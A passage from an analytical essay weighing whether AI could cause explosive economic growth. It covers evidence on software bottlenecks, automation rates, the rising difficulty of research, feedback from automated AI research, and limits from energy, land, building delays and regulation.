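In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier.

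Developers save their changes in batches called commits, then bundle commits into pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes enter the project. A release is the finished software, packaged for users. The table gives the increase at each of these stages 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column also includes agents that work alone for long periods.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools together |
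|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The drop from 180% to 30% overstates the bottleneck somewhat. Autonomous agents add to the first figure but not to the second, because they can't publish a release themselves. But the effect of interactive agents alone also shrinks, from 109% more commits to 20% more releases.

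Developers may adopt new tools just as they start a busy project, which would make the tools look more effective than they are. Demirer and colleagues tested for this using two products that contain no AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23% rise. Even if busy periods explained all of that 23%, most of the 109% would remain.

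To estimate σ, Demirer and colleagues assumed that each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and found that a value of 0.25 best fits the autocomplete results. They call this evidence suggestive because it assumes the same σ at every stage and holds human effort at the later stages fixed. With their values, unlimited free code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59%. Interactive agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, so the agents must help with more than writing code. They conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages as the tools improve.

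Users may be another bottleneck. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month on Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, which better AI programmers could fix. Or people may have little attention to spare for new apps, in which case better programmers would not help.

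### A company that changed how it reviews code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their monthly completed pull requests within a year.

They reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. He and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to AI, whose effect they put at 1.46-fold in their preferred estimate. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to allow for trends across the company.

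The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Estimates of the average gain from adoption using two stricter methods are about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

Review became the bottleneck because the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The company responded by giving much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

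An estimate based on a fixed workflow misses this kind of reorganisation. If the AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, human review of every change was never essential. If they don't, the company is producing worse software and may not know it yet. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, but that measure doesn't capture hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain.

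The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, because it set no limit on spending on the tools. Even there, adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Most large organisations depend on old systems, so their gains may arrive more slowly.

### How fast machines take over tasks

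Jones and Tonetti put the historical pace of automation at about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year, a figure that depends on ChatGPT's estimates. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but the draft gives no margin of error.

In a test that assumes the true rate is half as high, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

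At 1.7% a year, automation accounts for all of the 2.3% annual growth in labour productivity, leaving none to improvement in people. At half that rate, automation explains only 1.2 points. Improvement in people and other sources could then account for as much as 1.1 points, nearly all of the 1.2% annual growth in total factor productivity. The finding that machines improve much faster than people therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's counts. In software, the minimum gap falls to −1.0, so the calculation no longer shows that machines improved faster.

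A lower rate of automation also weakens the case for future acceleration. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

If people improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%, an automation rate of 1.7% makes Φ about 1, and half that rate makes it about 0.6. At the lower rate, if people's share of tasks shrinks without ever reaching zero, income per head would grow in the long run by a little over 1% a year instead of 19%. If people improved by 1.1% a year, it would grow by a little over 3%. So anyone who distrusts the counts has less reason to expect past trends to produce an acceleration, and to predict one they have to argue that AI will break with those trends.

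The blogger Bayesian Investor thinks AI changed the long-term trend about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. He also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer a weak link, though some other bottlenecks, such as energy, would remain.

That argument is sound within the model, so the disagreement is about timing. He expects AI to outperform people at all the tasks that growth requires by about 2030. For people's share of tasks to fall from 19% in 2023 to 1% by then, machines would have to take over about a third of people's remaining tasks every year.

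| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Year when people do only 1% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2196 |
| 4.2% (computer industry since 1987) | 2093 |
| 10% | 2052 |
| 34% | 2030 |

(These dates assume a constant rate, whereas automation speeds up in the simulations.)

His evidence for such a jump is that AI systems can complete ever longer tasks and that robots are becoming more dexterous. But the first trend mainly concerns cognitive work, and he says that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint on robots. The 2030 date therefore looks much too early for the whole economy. Still, even an automation rate of 10% a year, far slower than he expects, would leave people with almost no tasks by the middle of the century.

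### What the model leaves out

Dominic Coey suggested five changes to the model in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). He was responding to an earlier draft, in which output was 4% higher by 2040, but his main points also apply to the 29 March version.

In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task in the same proportion. Coey expects companies to direct research at their bottlenecks instead, because that is where it would be most profitable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, gives this some support. In its model, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, more capital goes to the tasks for which firms have little data, and automation keeps spreading. But strong incentives don't guarantee quick results, as the slow development of self-driving cars shows.

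Coey also proposes adding digital workers as a third way to do each task, alongside people and ordinary machines:

output of a task = machines × their productivity + people × their productivity + digital workers × their productivity

Adding digital workers to the model changes less than it seems to, because the model's machines can already replace people completely and investment can already add more of them. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they were good at tasks that other machines do badly, or if their numbers could grow faster.

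A more damaging criticism is that machines and people never work together on a task in the model, so a better computer doesn't help a worker whose task a machine can't do. In practice, an electrician might use AI to find a fault and then repair it by hand. If AI made people 5% better at their remaining tasks every year, growth would eventually settle at 5% instead of 0.5%, even if people kept 3% of tasks forever. The check with half the automation rate makes this more plausible. Some of what ChatGPT counted as automation may have been people doing the same tasks with better tools.

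Coey's other two points concern research. The model doesn't separate AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI. It also holds the research-returns parameter (φ) fixed, although AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work. He admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

Jones and Tonetti's March version, published 18 days after his post, still has a single stock of ideas. They accept that research effort presumably shifts when tasks become open to automation, though they say this about their estimates of past growth. They also allow for a break with history in the case where all machines improve as fast as computers, but they don't explain what would cause it.

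According to the newsletter Future Economist, Charles Jones conceded to an audience at Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI's progress over the past few years. He added that they may overlook obstacles to using it widely.

### Tasks that people want other people to do

Jones and Tonetti also count professional sport among the work that may stay human for decades. A good enough robot could play football, but most fans want to watch people. Chess fans still watch human players, decades after computers became better at the game. Some families will want a human nurse for a dying parent, and some couples will want a human priest at their wedding.

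This is the best argument that some tasks will stay human for good, because no technical advance can refute it. Such tasks slow growth only because people spend a growing share of their income on human services, whose output grows slowly. Unlike a bottleneck in a factory, a shortage of nurses or footballers doesn't stop machines from making more steel or robots.

Davidson gives three replies. The first is that preferences differ. Some people and countries won't mind a machine nurse, and their spending can keep growing with machine output. This reply works only if such people earn a large part of the world's income.

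His second reply is that states and firms compete for power, so they will never let their spending on things like weapons, energy and computing fall to almost nothing. That maintains some demand for machine output, but it can't sustain explosive growth unless this share of total spending is large. If machine goods made up a fifth of all spending and their output grew by 30% a year, they would add only 6 percentage points to total growth. For total growth of 30%, their output would have to grow by 150% a year.

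The third reply, that growth can surge before human services take up most of people's spending, is the most important for this century. Suppose the supply of those services is fixed while machine output grows by 30% a year. By the time human services make up half of all spending, growth has fallen to about 15%. The table shows what happens by that point, where σ measures how readily people accept machine products in place of human services.

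| Starting share of spending on human services | σ | Years until the share reaches half | Increase in total output by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 5 | 2.7-fold |
| 5% | 0.5 | 11 | 10-fold |
| 20% | 0.3 | 2 | 1.5-fold |
| 20% | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5-fold |

If people start out spending little on human services and are fairly flexible, output grows about 23% a year for 11 years, fast enough to count as transformative. If they start out spending a fifth of their income on them and are inflexible, the rapid growth ends after about two years.

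The table probably underestimates how long the surge would last, because workers displaced by machines could become carers, coaches and performers. If a twentieth of the workforce provided human services at the start and everyone else joined them, the supply of those services could rise up to 20-fold. A preference for human work could therefore end explosive growth, but it gives little reason to think that growth will never surge.

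### What evidence from the 2020s can show about 2100

The software studies are good evidence that weak links exist. Developers using AI write many times more code but release only slightly more software. Anyone who predicts explosive growth within a few years because AI can program has to explain why the rest of the economy would avoid the same problem.

The studies are much weaker evidence about the end of the century. They cover a few years in one industry, and the bottlenecks they found were already changing. In 2022 AI tools helped only with writing code. By 2025 some agents could produce whole pull requests, and the company that He and colleagues studied had AI systems checking most of the results within months of its new target. The next bottlenecks may be harder to remove, especially if they involve old systems, physical work or people's attention.

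Another decade or two of data may not settle the matter either, because the possible endings of Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation look alike for 75 years. They chose the permanent human share of 3% as an illustration, not an estimate. Ruling out transformative AI by 2100 because of weak links would require showing that automation will stay close to its historical pace or that people will keep enough essential tasks to prevent even a temporary surge. Past data make slow automation a reasonable guess, but they can't show how many tasks will still need people in 70 years.

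## Whether research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up

By the early 2010s, the United States was putting about 23 times as much effort into research as in the 1930s, yet its productivity was growing no faster. Anyone who expects AI systems doing research to cause explosive growth has to explain why adding so many human researchers didn't. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this objection to the hope that AI will supply millions of brilliant scientists.

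The objection is strong against the idea that AI scientists alone would be enough. It is much weaker if machines also do most production, because growth can then accelerate no matter how hard research becomes. That acceleration may still be too slow to matter this century.

### How much harder ideas have become

The standard evidence comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by the number of researchers. To count researchers over 80 years, it divides US spending on research and other intellectual products, such as software and films, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

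In a 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that US research effort had grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by 5.1% a year, or 41-fold in total. At that rate, productivity halves about every 13 years, so the US has to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

The research-returns parameter φ follows from comparing this decline with the progress made:

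1 − φ = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of technology

Across the whole economy, research productivity falls by about 5% a year and technology grows by about 1.5%, a ratio of more than 3. The ratio is 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the later estimate, so φ, which is 1 minus the ratio, is −2.4 or −2.1 respectively. If φ is −2.1, the next 1% improvement takes 8.6 times as much research effort once technology has doubled.

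Some fields are much less demanding than others.

| What researchers improve | φ | Effort needed for the same percentage gain after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 0.8 | 1.15 times |
| Sales, value or staff of listed US firms | −0.8 to 0.1 | 1.9 to 3.5 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | −2.1 | 8.6 times |
| Corn yields | −6.2 to −3.5 | 23 to 147 times |

The decline is hard to dispute. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms in the sample, and Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patents later in life and working in larger teams. The figure of −2.1 is less certain. Productivity also grows for reasons other than research, such as workers moving to better firms, and the count leaves out research done abroad. Some companies may do research mainly to protect their market position, which would make ideas look harder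 to find than they are.

Bloom and colleagues also assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If researchers often duplicate one another's work, φ is higher than −2.1. But the data still imply that permanently doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25%, and the conditions for acceleration depend on the size of that increase.

The forum essay *Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out that growth can continue if research effort rises fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Human effort may not keep up, so the question is whether AI could take over.

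### If AI does only the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research and people do all the other work. The number of workers, L, is fixed, and the economy spends a constant share of its output on AI researchers, K:

Y = A × L

new ideas each year = A^φ × K

If technology (A) doubles, output doubles, and so does the number of AI researchers. The yearly flow of new ideas is therefore multiplied by 2 × 2^φ. But A has doubled too, so its growth rate is multiplied by only 2^φ. Growth accelerates if φ is above 0, stays constant if it is 0 and slows if it is below 0.

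With an exponent of −2.1, each doubling of technology cuts the growth rate to 23% of its previous level. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling would cut it to 12%. AI researchers reduce the decline because their number rises with output, but they don't reverse it.

AI could still cause a surge in technological growth. If it suddenly increased research effort tenfold, growth in technology would jump from 1.33% a year to about 13%. The level of technology would double in roughly 12 years, but by then growth would have fallen to 3%, and after 50 years it would be below 1%. Even a hundredfold increase would keep growth above 20% for only about two years. These examples assume that ten times as many AI researchers produce ten times as many ideas, so they probably exaggerate the surge.

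Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating research may not transform growth by itself.

### If AI does production too

Once machines can also do all the work in production, output is proportional to capital, as in the Y = AK case. Growth then accelerates for any value of φ, though more slowly if φ is very negative.

Land and other inputs that nobody can expand weaken this result. Suppose they have an exponent of β in production, and machines and AI workers have the rest:

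Y = A × K^(1−β) × land^β

Research again uses a constant share of output. To see whether growth accelerates, suppose capital and research effort both double. The extra capital multiplies output by 2^(1−β). Technology, A, grows at a rate proportional to research effort divided by A^(1−φ), so the extra research makes it grow faster until A^(1−φ) has also doubled. Technology is then 2^(1/(1−φ)) times its original level, which is the 25% gain when φ is −2.1.

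Growth accelerates if these two gains together more than double output:

(1 − β) + 1/(1 − φ) > 1, or β < 1/(1 − φ)

At −2.1, growth accelerates only if fixed inputs have a weight below about 0.32. With a weight of 0.05, doubling capital and research eventually multiplies output by 2.4, so growth accelerates. With a weight of 0.5, output eventually rises only 1.8-fold, so growth slows. Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.68% threshold is based on this condition.

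The derivation assumes that machines can do every task, that the economy invests a constant share of output and that φ never changes. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between land and everything else, which keeps β constant. If the elasticity is below 1, land's share of income will rise as the economy grows, and that share could eventually pass the limit even if it starts far below it.

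The condition also leaves out timing, which matters for a question about this century. The table shows how long growth takes to reach 30% a year on the model's long-run path when φ is −2.1 and capital doesn't wear out.

| Share of fixed inputs (β) | Starting from 3% growth | Starting from 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 years | 27 years |
| 0.05 | 140 years | 31 years |
| 0.1 | 165 years | 37 years |
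| 0.2 | 275 years | 61 years |
| 0.3 | about 1,360 years | about 300 years |

When fixed inputs are unimportant, the difficulty of research can delay the acceleration past the end of the century but can't stop it. The length of the delay depends mostly on how fast the economy is growing when full automation begins, and therefore on how cheap AI workers are at that point. If φ were 0 and there were no fixed inputs, the 123 years would fall to 60 and the 27 years to 13.

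### Why AI itself may improve more easily

Whole-economy estimates may be too pessimistic about research on AI and the chips it runs on, which matters most here. Research productivity did fall faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, and keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. But chip density grew by about 35% a year, so the added difficulty was spread over a lot of progress, and each step made the next only slightly harder. With φ at 0.8, doubling research effort would eventually make chips 32 times as dense as they would otherwise be.

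These gains are not directly comparable with gains in economic productivity. A chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as useful for everything, and φ depends on how progress is measured. If usefulness grew only 7% a year while density grew 35%, the same growth in research effort would give a φ of 0 instead of 0.8.

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that this efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort has also tripled every year, because staff and computing for experiments have each grown about that fast. Equal growth rates imply that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, while the same doubling produces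 a gain of 25% for the whole economy.

Both of these growth rates are rough. Estimates of algorithmic progress that cover the full process of building a system range from about 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, and companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets. Better algorithms may also depend on more hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had improved more at large scales than at small ones, so automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might make less progress than the past trend implies. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have concentrated on large-scale algorithms because they expected more chips. In that case, they could look for other kinds of algorithms if the supply stopped growing.

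### Is automating AI research enough?

Some technologists argue that automating AI research would be enough to cause explosive growth, because the automated researchers would solve whatever problems still kept AI from doing other work. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek examined that claim in slides, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), and a paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026).

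One economic model includes several fields of research, and progress in each speeds up the others. Better software makes chip designers more productive, for example, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

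Two fields can sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 10% improvement in software eventually leads to a further 6% improvement in both software and chips, and a 10% improvement in chips does the same. If software improvements fed back only into software, they would shrink from 10% to 6% to 3.6%. But if both fields improve by 10%, each then improves by another 12%, with 6% coming from its own progress and 6% from the other's, and by 14.4% in the round after that.

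In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Output becomes infinite within six years, compared with about four decades in Jones and Tonetti's fast case. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough, but economists on the weak-links side doubt that it will.

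The result is still a good reply to the argument from history, because it doesn't depend on returns to research diminishing slowly across the whole economy. Fast progress in AI could increase research effort in other fields far more quickly than universities ever have. If effective research effort in every field doubled each year, productivity growth would rise from 1.33% to over 20% a year in about seven years, even with φ at −2.1. Research effort would by then be 128 times its starting level, whereas human research effort took about eight decades to rise 23-fold.

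Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, gives rough odds for three kinds of feedback in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It thinks better software alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress in AI, better chip technology alone about 65%, and greater chip production alone about 80%. The odds are higher for the slower processes. Building factories takes longer than copying software, but more factories make more chips even without new ideas.

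Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. All of these probabilities are for AI progress, not for 30% economic growth.

### Bottlenecks within research

The reply to the argument from history fails if AI can't increase effective research effort in most fields. A drug company with unlimited AI chemists would still have to wait for clinical trials. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit progress.

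The weak-links formula for one-off gains shows how much the last of these can matter. The table assumes that AI supplies unlimited amounts of some research tasks while work on the rest stays fixed. The gain in technology is calculated with φ = −2.1.

| Share of research costs that AI takes over | Research effort and eventual gain in technology at σ = 0.3 | Research effort and eventual gain in technology at σ = 0.5 |
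|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times, 10% | 2 times, 25% |
| 90% | 2.7 times, 37% | 10 times, 110% |
| 99% | 7.2 times, 89% | 100 times, 340% |

Even perfect AI that takes over 90% of research costs would therefore raise technology by only 37% at the lower elasticity.

AI companies have bottlenecks too, including the computing power they need for experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If an automated researcher has a thousand good ideas but only enough chips to test ten, more ideas won't help much. But it might still speed up research by choosing better experiments or learning as much from smaller ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

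Some kinds of improvement also soon reach a limit. If a program already uses half of its chip's computing capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. AI could therefore produce a burst of progress by fixing whatever is easiest to test, such as slow code, and then be held back by the parts it can't yet improve.

### What AI companies' experience shows so far

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the feedback from AI to AI research is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. On their estimates, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a system's score by about 4.5 points. Since they assume that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort, a system 4.5 points better would have to double research effort for the process to sustain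 itself, or roughly 15% more effort per point.

They estimate the figure roughly by comparing two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by about 48%, which would improve the algorithms by 48%, so each round of improvement would be smaller than the last.

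The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and engineers' work is only one part of research. If it made up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain would add only about 3% per point.

The 15% threshold may also be too high. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the highest estimate, while research effort only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the process would already be sustaining itself at 9% a point. But if research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold would be higher than 15%. That is quite possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

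A second method mentioned in the paper supports the view that the feedback is still too weak. Older estimates imply that one extra point of capability is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the system. Its effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget that goes to running AI. If the figure is 30%, companies would need to spend about half their research budgets on running AI for each point to raise total research effort by 15%, and if it is 15%, even the entire budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low.

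In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate is some evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026, but plausible changes to its inputs reverse the result.

Other evidence shows that AI researchers use AI much more than they used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from chatbots that wrote snippets of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

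Code and spending are poor measures of discovery, as the gap between software written and software released showed. More direct evidence comes from comparing AI and human decisions about what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This suggests that the need for human judgement may not limit research for long, although Anthropic was assessing its own system.

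*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI is on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. That forecast is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, because the feedback could be weak today and much stronger once people do only a few of the tasks.

### The feedback today and the feedback by 2100

The estimate for 2026 deliberately leaves out slower feedback. It holds the number of chips fixed, which makes sense for judging whether software could take off within months. Over decades, though, better AI would bring in more money, and companies would spend some of it on more chips and data.

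Cunningham and colleagues show that feedback through the economy adds to the feedback from software. Progress sustains itself if the combined strength reaches 1. By their figures, software alone contributes about 0.56, so the economy would have to contribute another 0.44. They have no good estimate of that contribution, because nobody knows how much a given improvement in AI adds to output.

The strength of the feedback will also change. It has probably been rising, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. It could later fall if easy improvements run out, chips become scarce or local opposition blocks new data centres. A single measurement from 2026 can't show which effect will be stronger in 2050.

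Even if AI research begins to accelerate by itself, economic growth may not accelerate with it. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is most likely to start in tasks that computers can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. AI could become far better than people at these while improving only slowly at nursing, construction or running a business. Most of the economy's work would still need people, and growth would look more like the case in which AI does only the research. For growth to keep accelerating at the φ that Bloom and colleagues estimated, the faster research would have to produce machines that can do most of that other work too.

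## Whether physical inputs, regulation or slow adoption would cap growth

Machines that could do all of the economy's work would still need energy, land and materials, time to build and test things, and legal permission to operate. Most growth models leave these needs out. *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, discusses what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow growth. He gave a 10 to 20% chance that growth would reach ten times its usual rate for at least a decade, and Besiroglu gave 65%.

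Clancy doesn't think any single bottleneck would be enough to cap growth, but he expects the effects of different bottlenecks to add up. Materials might be scarce in one industry and data in another, while regulation might delay a third.

### Nine counterarguments

Erdil and Besiroglu rated nine counterarguments by the chance that each would prevent explosive growth.

| Counterargument | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
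|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or some kinds of capital can't expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% |
| AI systems don't reliably do what people want | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer work done by people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | 1–10% |
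| Physics sets a limit | 1–10% |

They take regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation most seriously, and also treat unreliable AI as a real possibility. They give the statistical objection the same rating, but it concerns only measurement, since the economy could change just as fast even if the change didn't appear in the figures.

No objection is given more than a one-in-three chance of preventing explosive growth, but together the nine could matter a great deal. If they were independent, the chance that none prevented explosive growth would be 57% at the low end of every range and 9% at the high end. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against combining them this way because the objections share causes and tend to be right or wrong together, which makes it less likely that at least one applies than if they were independent. Even after weighing all nine, Erdil and Besiroglu think it unreasonable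 to put the chance of explosive growth below 20%, given AI that can do most or all tasks.

### How long energy and land would last

Growth of 30% a year multiplies output about 190 times in 20 years and 2,600 times in 30. If energy use per unit of output stayed constant, total energy use would rise by the same factors.

Erdil and Besiroglu put world energy use at 4 × 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching Earth at 4.4 × 10^16 watts, about 1,100 times as much. Elsewhere in the same paper they say that people use about 0.01% of this sunlight, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold increase. The second figure is probably closer, because Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. The choice makes less difference than it seems to, since

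years of growth = log(possible increase) ÷ log(1.3)

| Share of sunlight that people can use | Years of 30% growth, if sunlight is 1,100 times today's energy use | Years of 30% growth, if it is 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 | 35 |
| 10% | 18 | 26 |
| 1% | 9 | 18 |

Ordinary efficiency gains would help little. If the energy needed per unit of output fell by 2% a year, the 27 years would extend only to 29. A change in what people buy could help more. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Korinek said that much of the growth would probably come from better and newer goods, not larger quantities. For example, homes might become much nicer without doubling in number every three years.

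Land could run out sooner. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If built-up land had to grow in proportion to output, 30% annual growth would fill the rest in 16 years, leaving no farms or forests. Taller buildings and better use of existing sites would make the land last longer.

Clancy also mentions materials such as rare earth metals as a possible limit. Besiroglu replies that a material would hold growth back only if it were vital, had no substitute even with much better technology, and were so scarce that even great effort couldn't increase the supply about tenfold. He says he doesn't know whether rare earths meet these conditions. A material whose supply could increase tenfold could still limit a long period of growth, because at 30% a year demand would outgrow that supply in less than nine years unless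 firms learned to use less.

Physical limits therefore make several decades of 30% growth very unlikely unless the economy can produce far more from the same resources. They don't exclude a burst of ten or fifteen years, and even a single year above 30% counts as explosive growth. But these figures measure only how much energy and land exist. To use them, people or robots would have to build power stations and factories extraordinarily fast.

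### Building and testing take time

When a factory takes years to build, the factories opening this year reflect what a smaller economy could afford when construction began. The faster the economy grows, the more this delay costs. Erdil and Besiroglu model it in a fully automated economy where output is proportional to capital. Their equations imply

growth without delays = g + g² × T

Here g is the actual growth rate and T is the average delay in years.

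| Average delay | Actual growth, if it would be 30% without delays | Growth without delays needed to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 39% |
| 3 years | 19% | 57% |
| 5 years | 16% | 75% |
| 10 years | 13% | 120% |

A five-year delay lowers growth by less than half a percentage point in an economy that would otherwise grow by 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu think delays of a few years are likely, and in one example these reduce growth to about 62% of its undelayed rate. They consider this small compared with their uncertainty about the cost of AI workers and the share of output invested. That's reasonable for a rough forecast, but the same reduction would cut 30% growth to less than 19%.

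Some inputs can grow much faster than 30% a year. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use, for example, has recently grown by roughly 130% a year. But chipmakers could draw workers, electricity and equipment from a much larger economy, and the economy as a whole has no larger economy to draw from.

Experiments take time too. Clancy points out that crops take time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can test it. Suppose a project takes four years, half for thinking and half for waiting on tests. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes two years. To finish ten times as fast, researchers would also have to cut the waiting to less than five months.

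Besiroglu thinks AI systems could speed up physical experimentation by launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year, designing more informative experiments, and replacing some tests with simulations. Clancy calls these arguments speculative. They are most convincing in engineering, where researchers can often simulate a design or build many versions. They are weaker for a drug whose side effects appear after ten years, because testing more patients doesn't shorten the wait.

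### Ceilings on essential tasks

Research can't improve every technology forever. Benjamin Jones told Understanding AI that the second law of thermodynamics limits energy efficiency, and that congestion would limit travel times even if every car drove itself. Aghion and his co-authors modelled the general problem and showed that a ceiling on the productivity of one essential task puts a ceiling on the productivity of the whole economy.

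Davidson accepts that productivity in a task can reach a ceiling, but replies that a fully automated economy could keep growing by adding machines. Two lorries carry twice as much as one, even if neither can go any faster. The ceiling therefore stops growth only if the task also needs an input that nobody can expand, such as space on a crowded road.

Davidson also argues that if such ceilings were common, at least one of the economy's many essential tasks should already have permanently held back overall productivity, and none has. This is some evidence that most ceilings are still far away. However, 20 years of 30% growth would raise output about as much as 180 years of 3% growth, so the economy could reach ceilings it has never come near.

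Computing probably has the most room to grow. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that Earth could physically support enough computing to run 10^17 virtual workers, roughly ten million times the world's population. If each worker needed as much energy as the average person uses now, there would still be room for 1,000 to 10,000 times the present population.

### Restrictions on AI and on its use

Governments may find AI easier to restrict than most software, because developers need huge amounts of data and computing power to train the best systems. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that governments could limit the largest training runs, ban AI from certain kinds of work, or use copyright law to keep data out of training.

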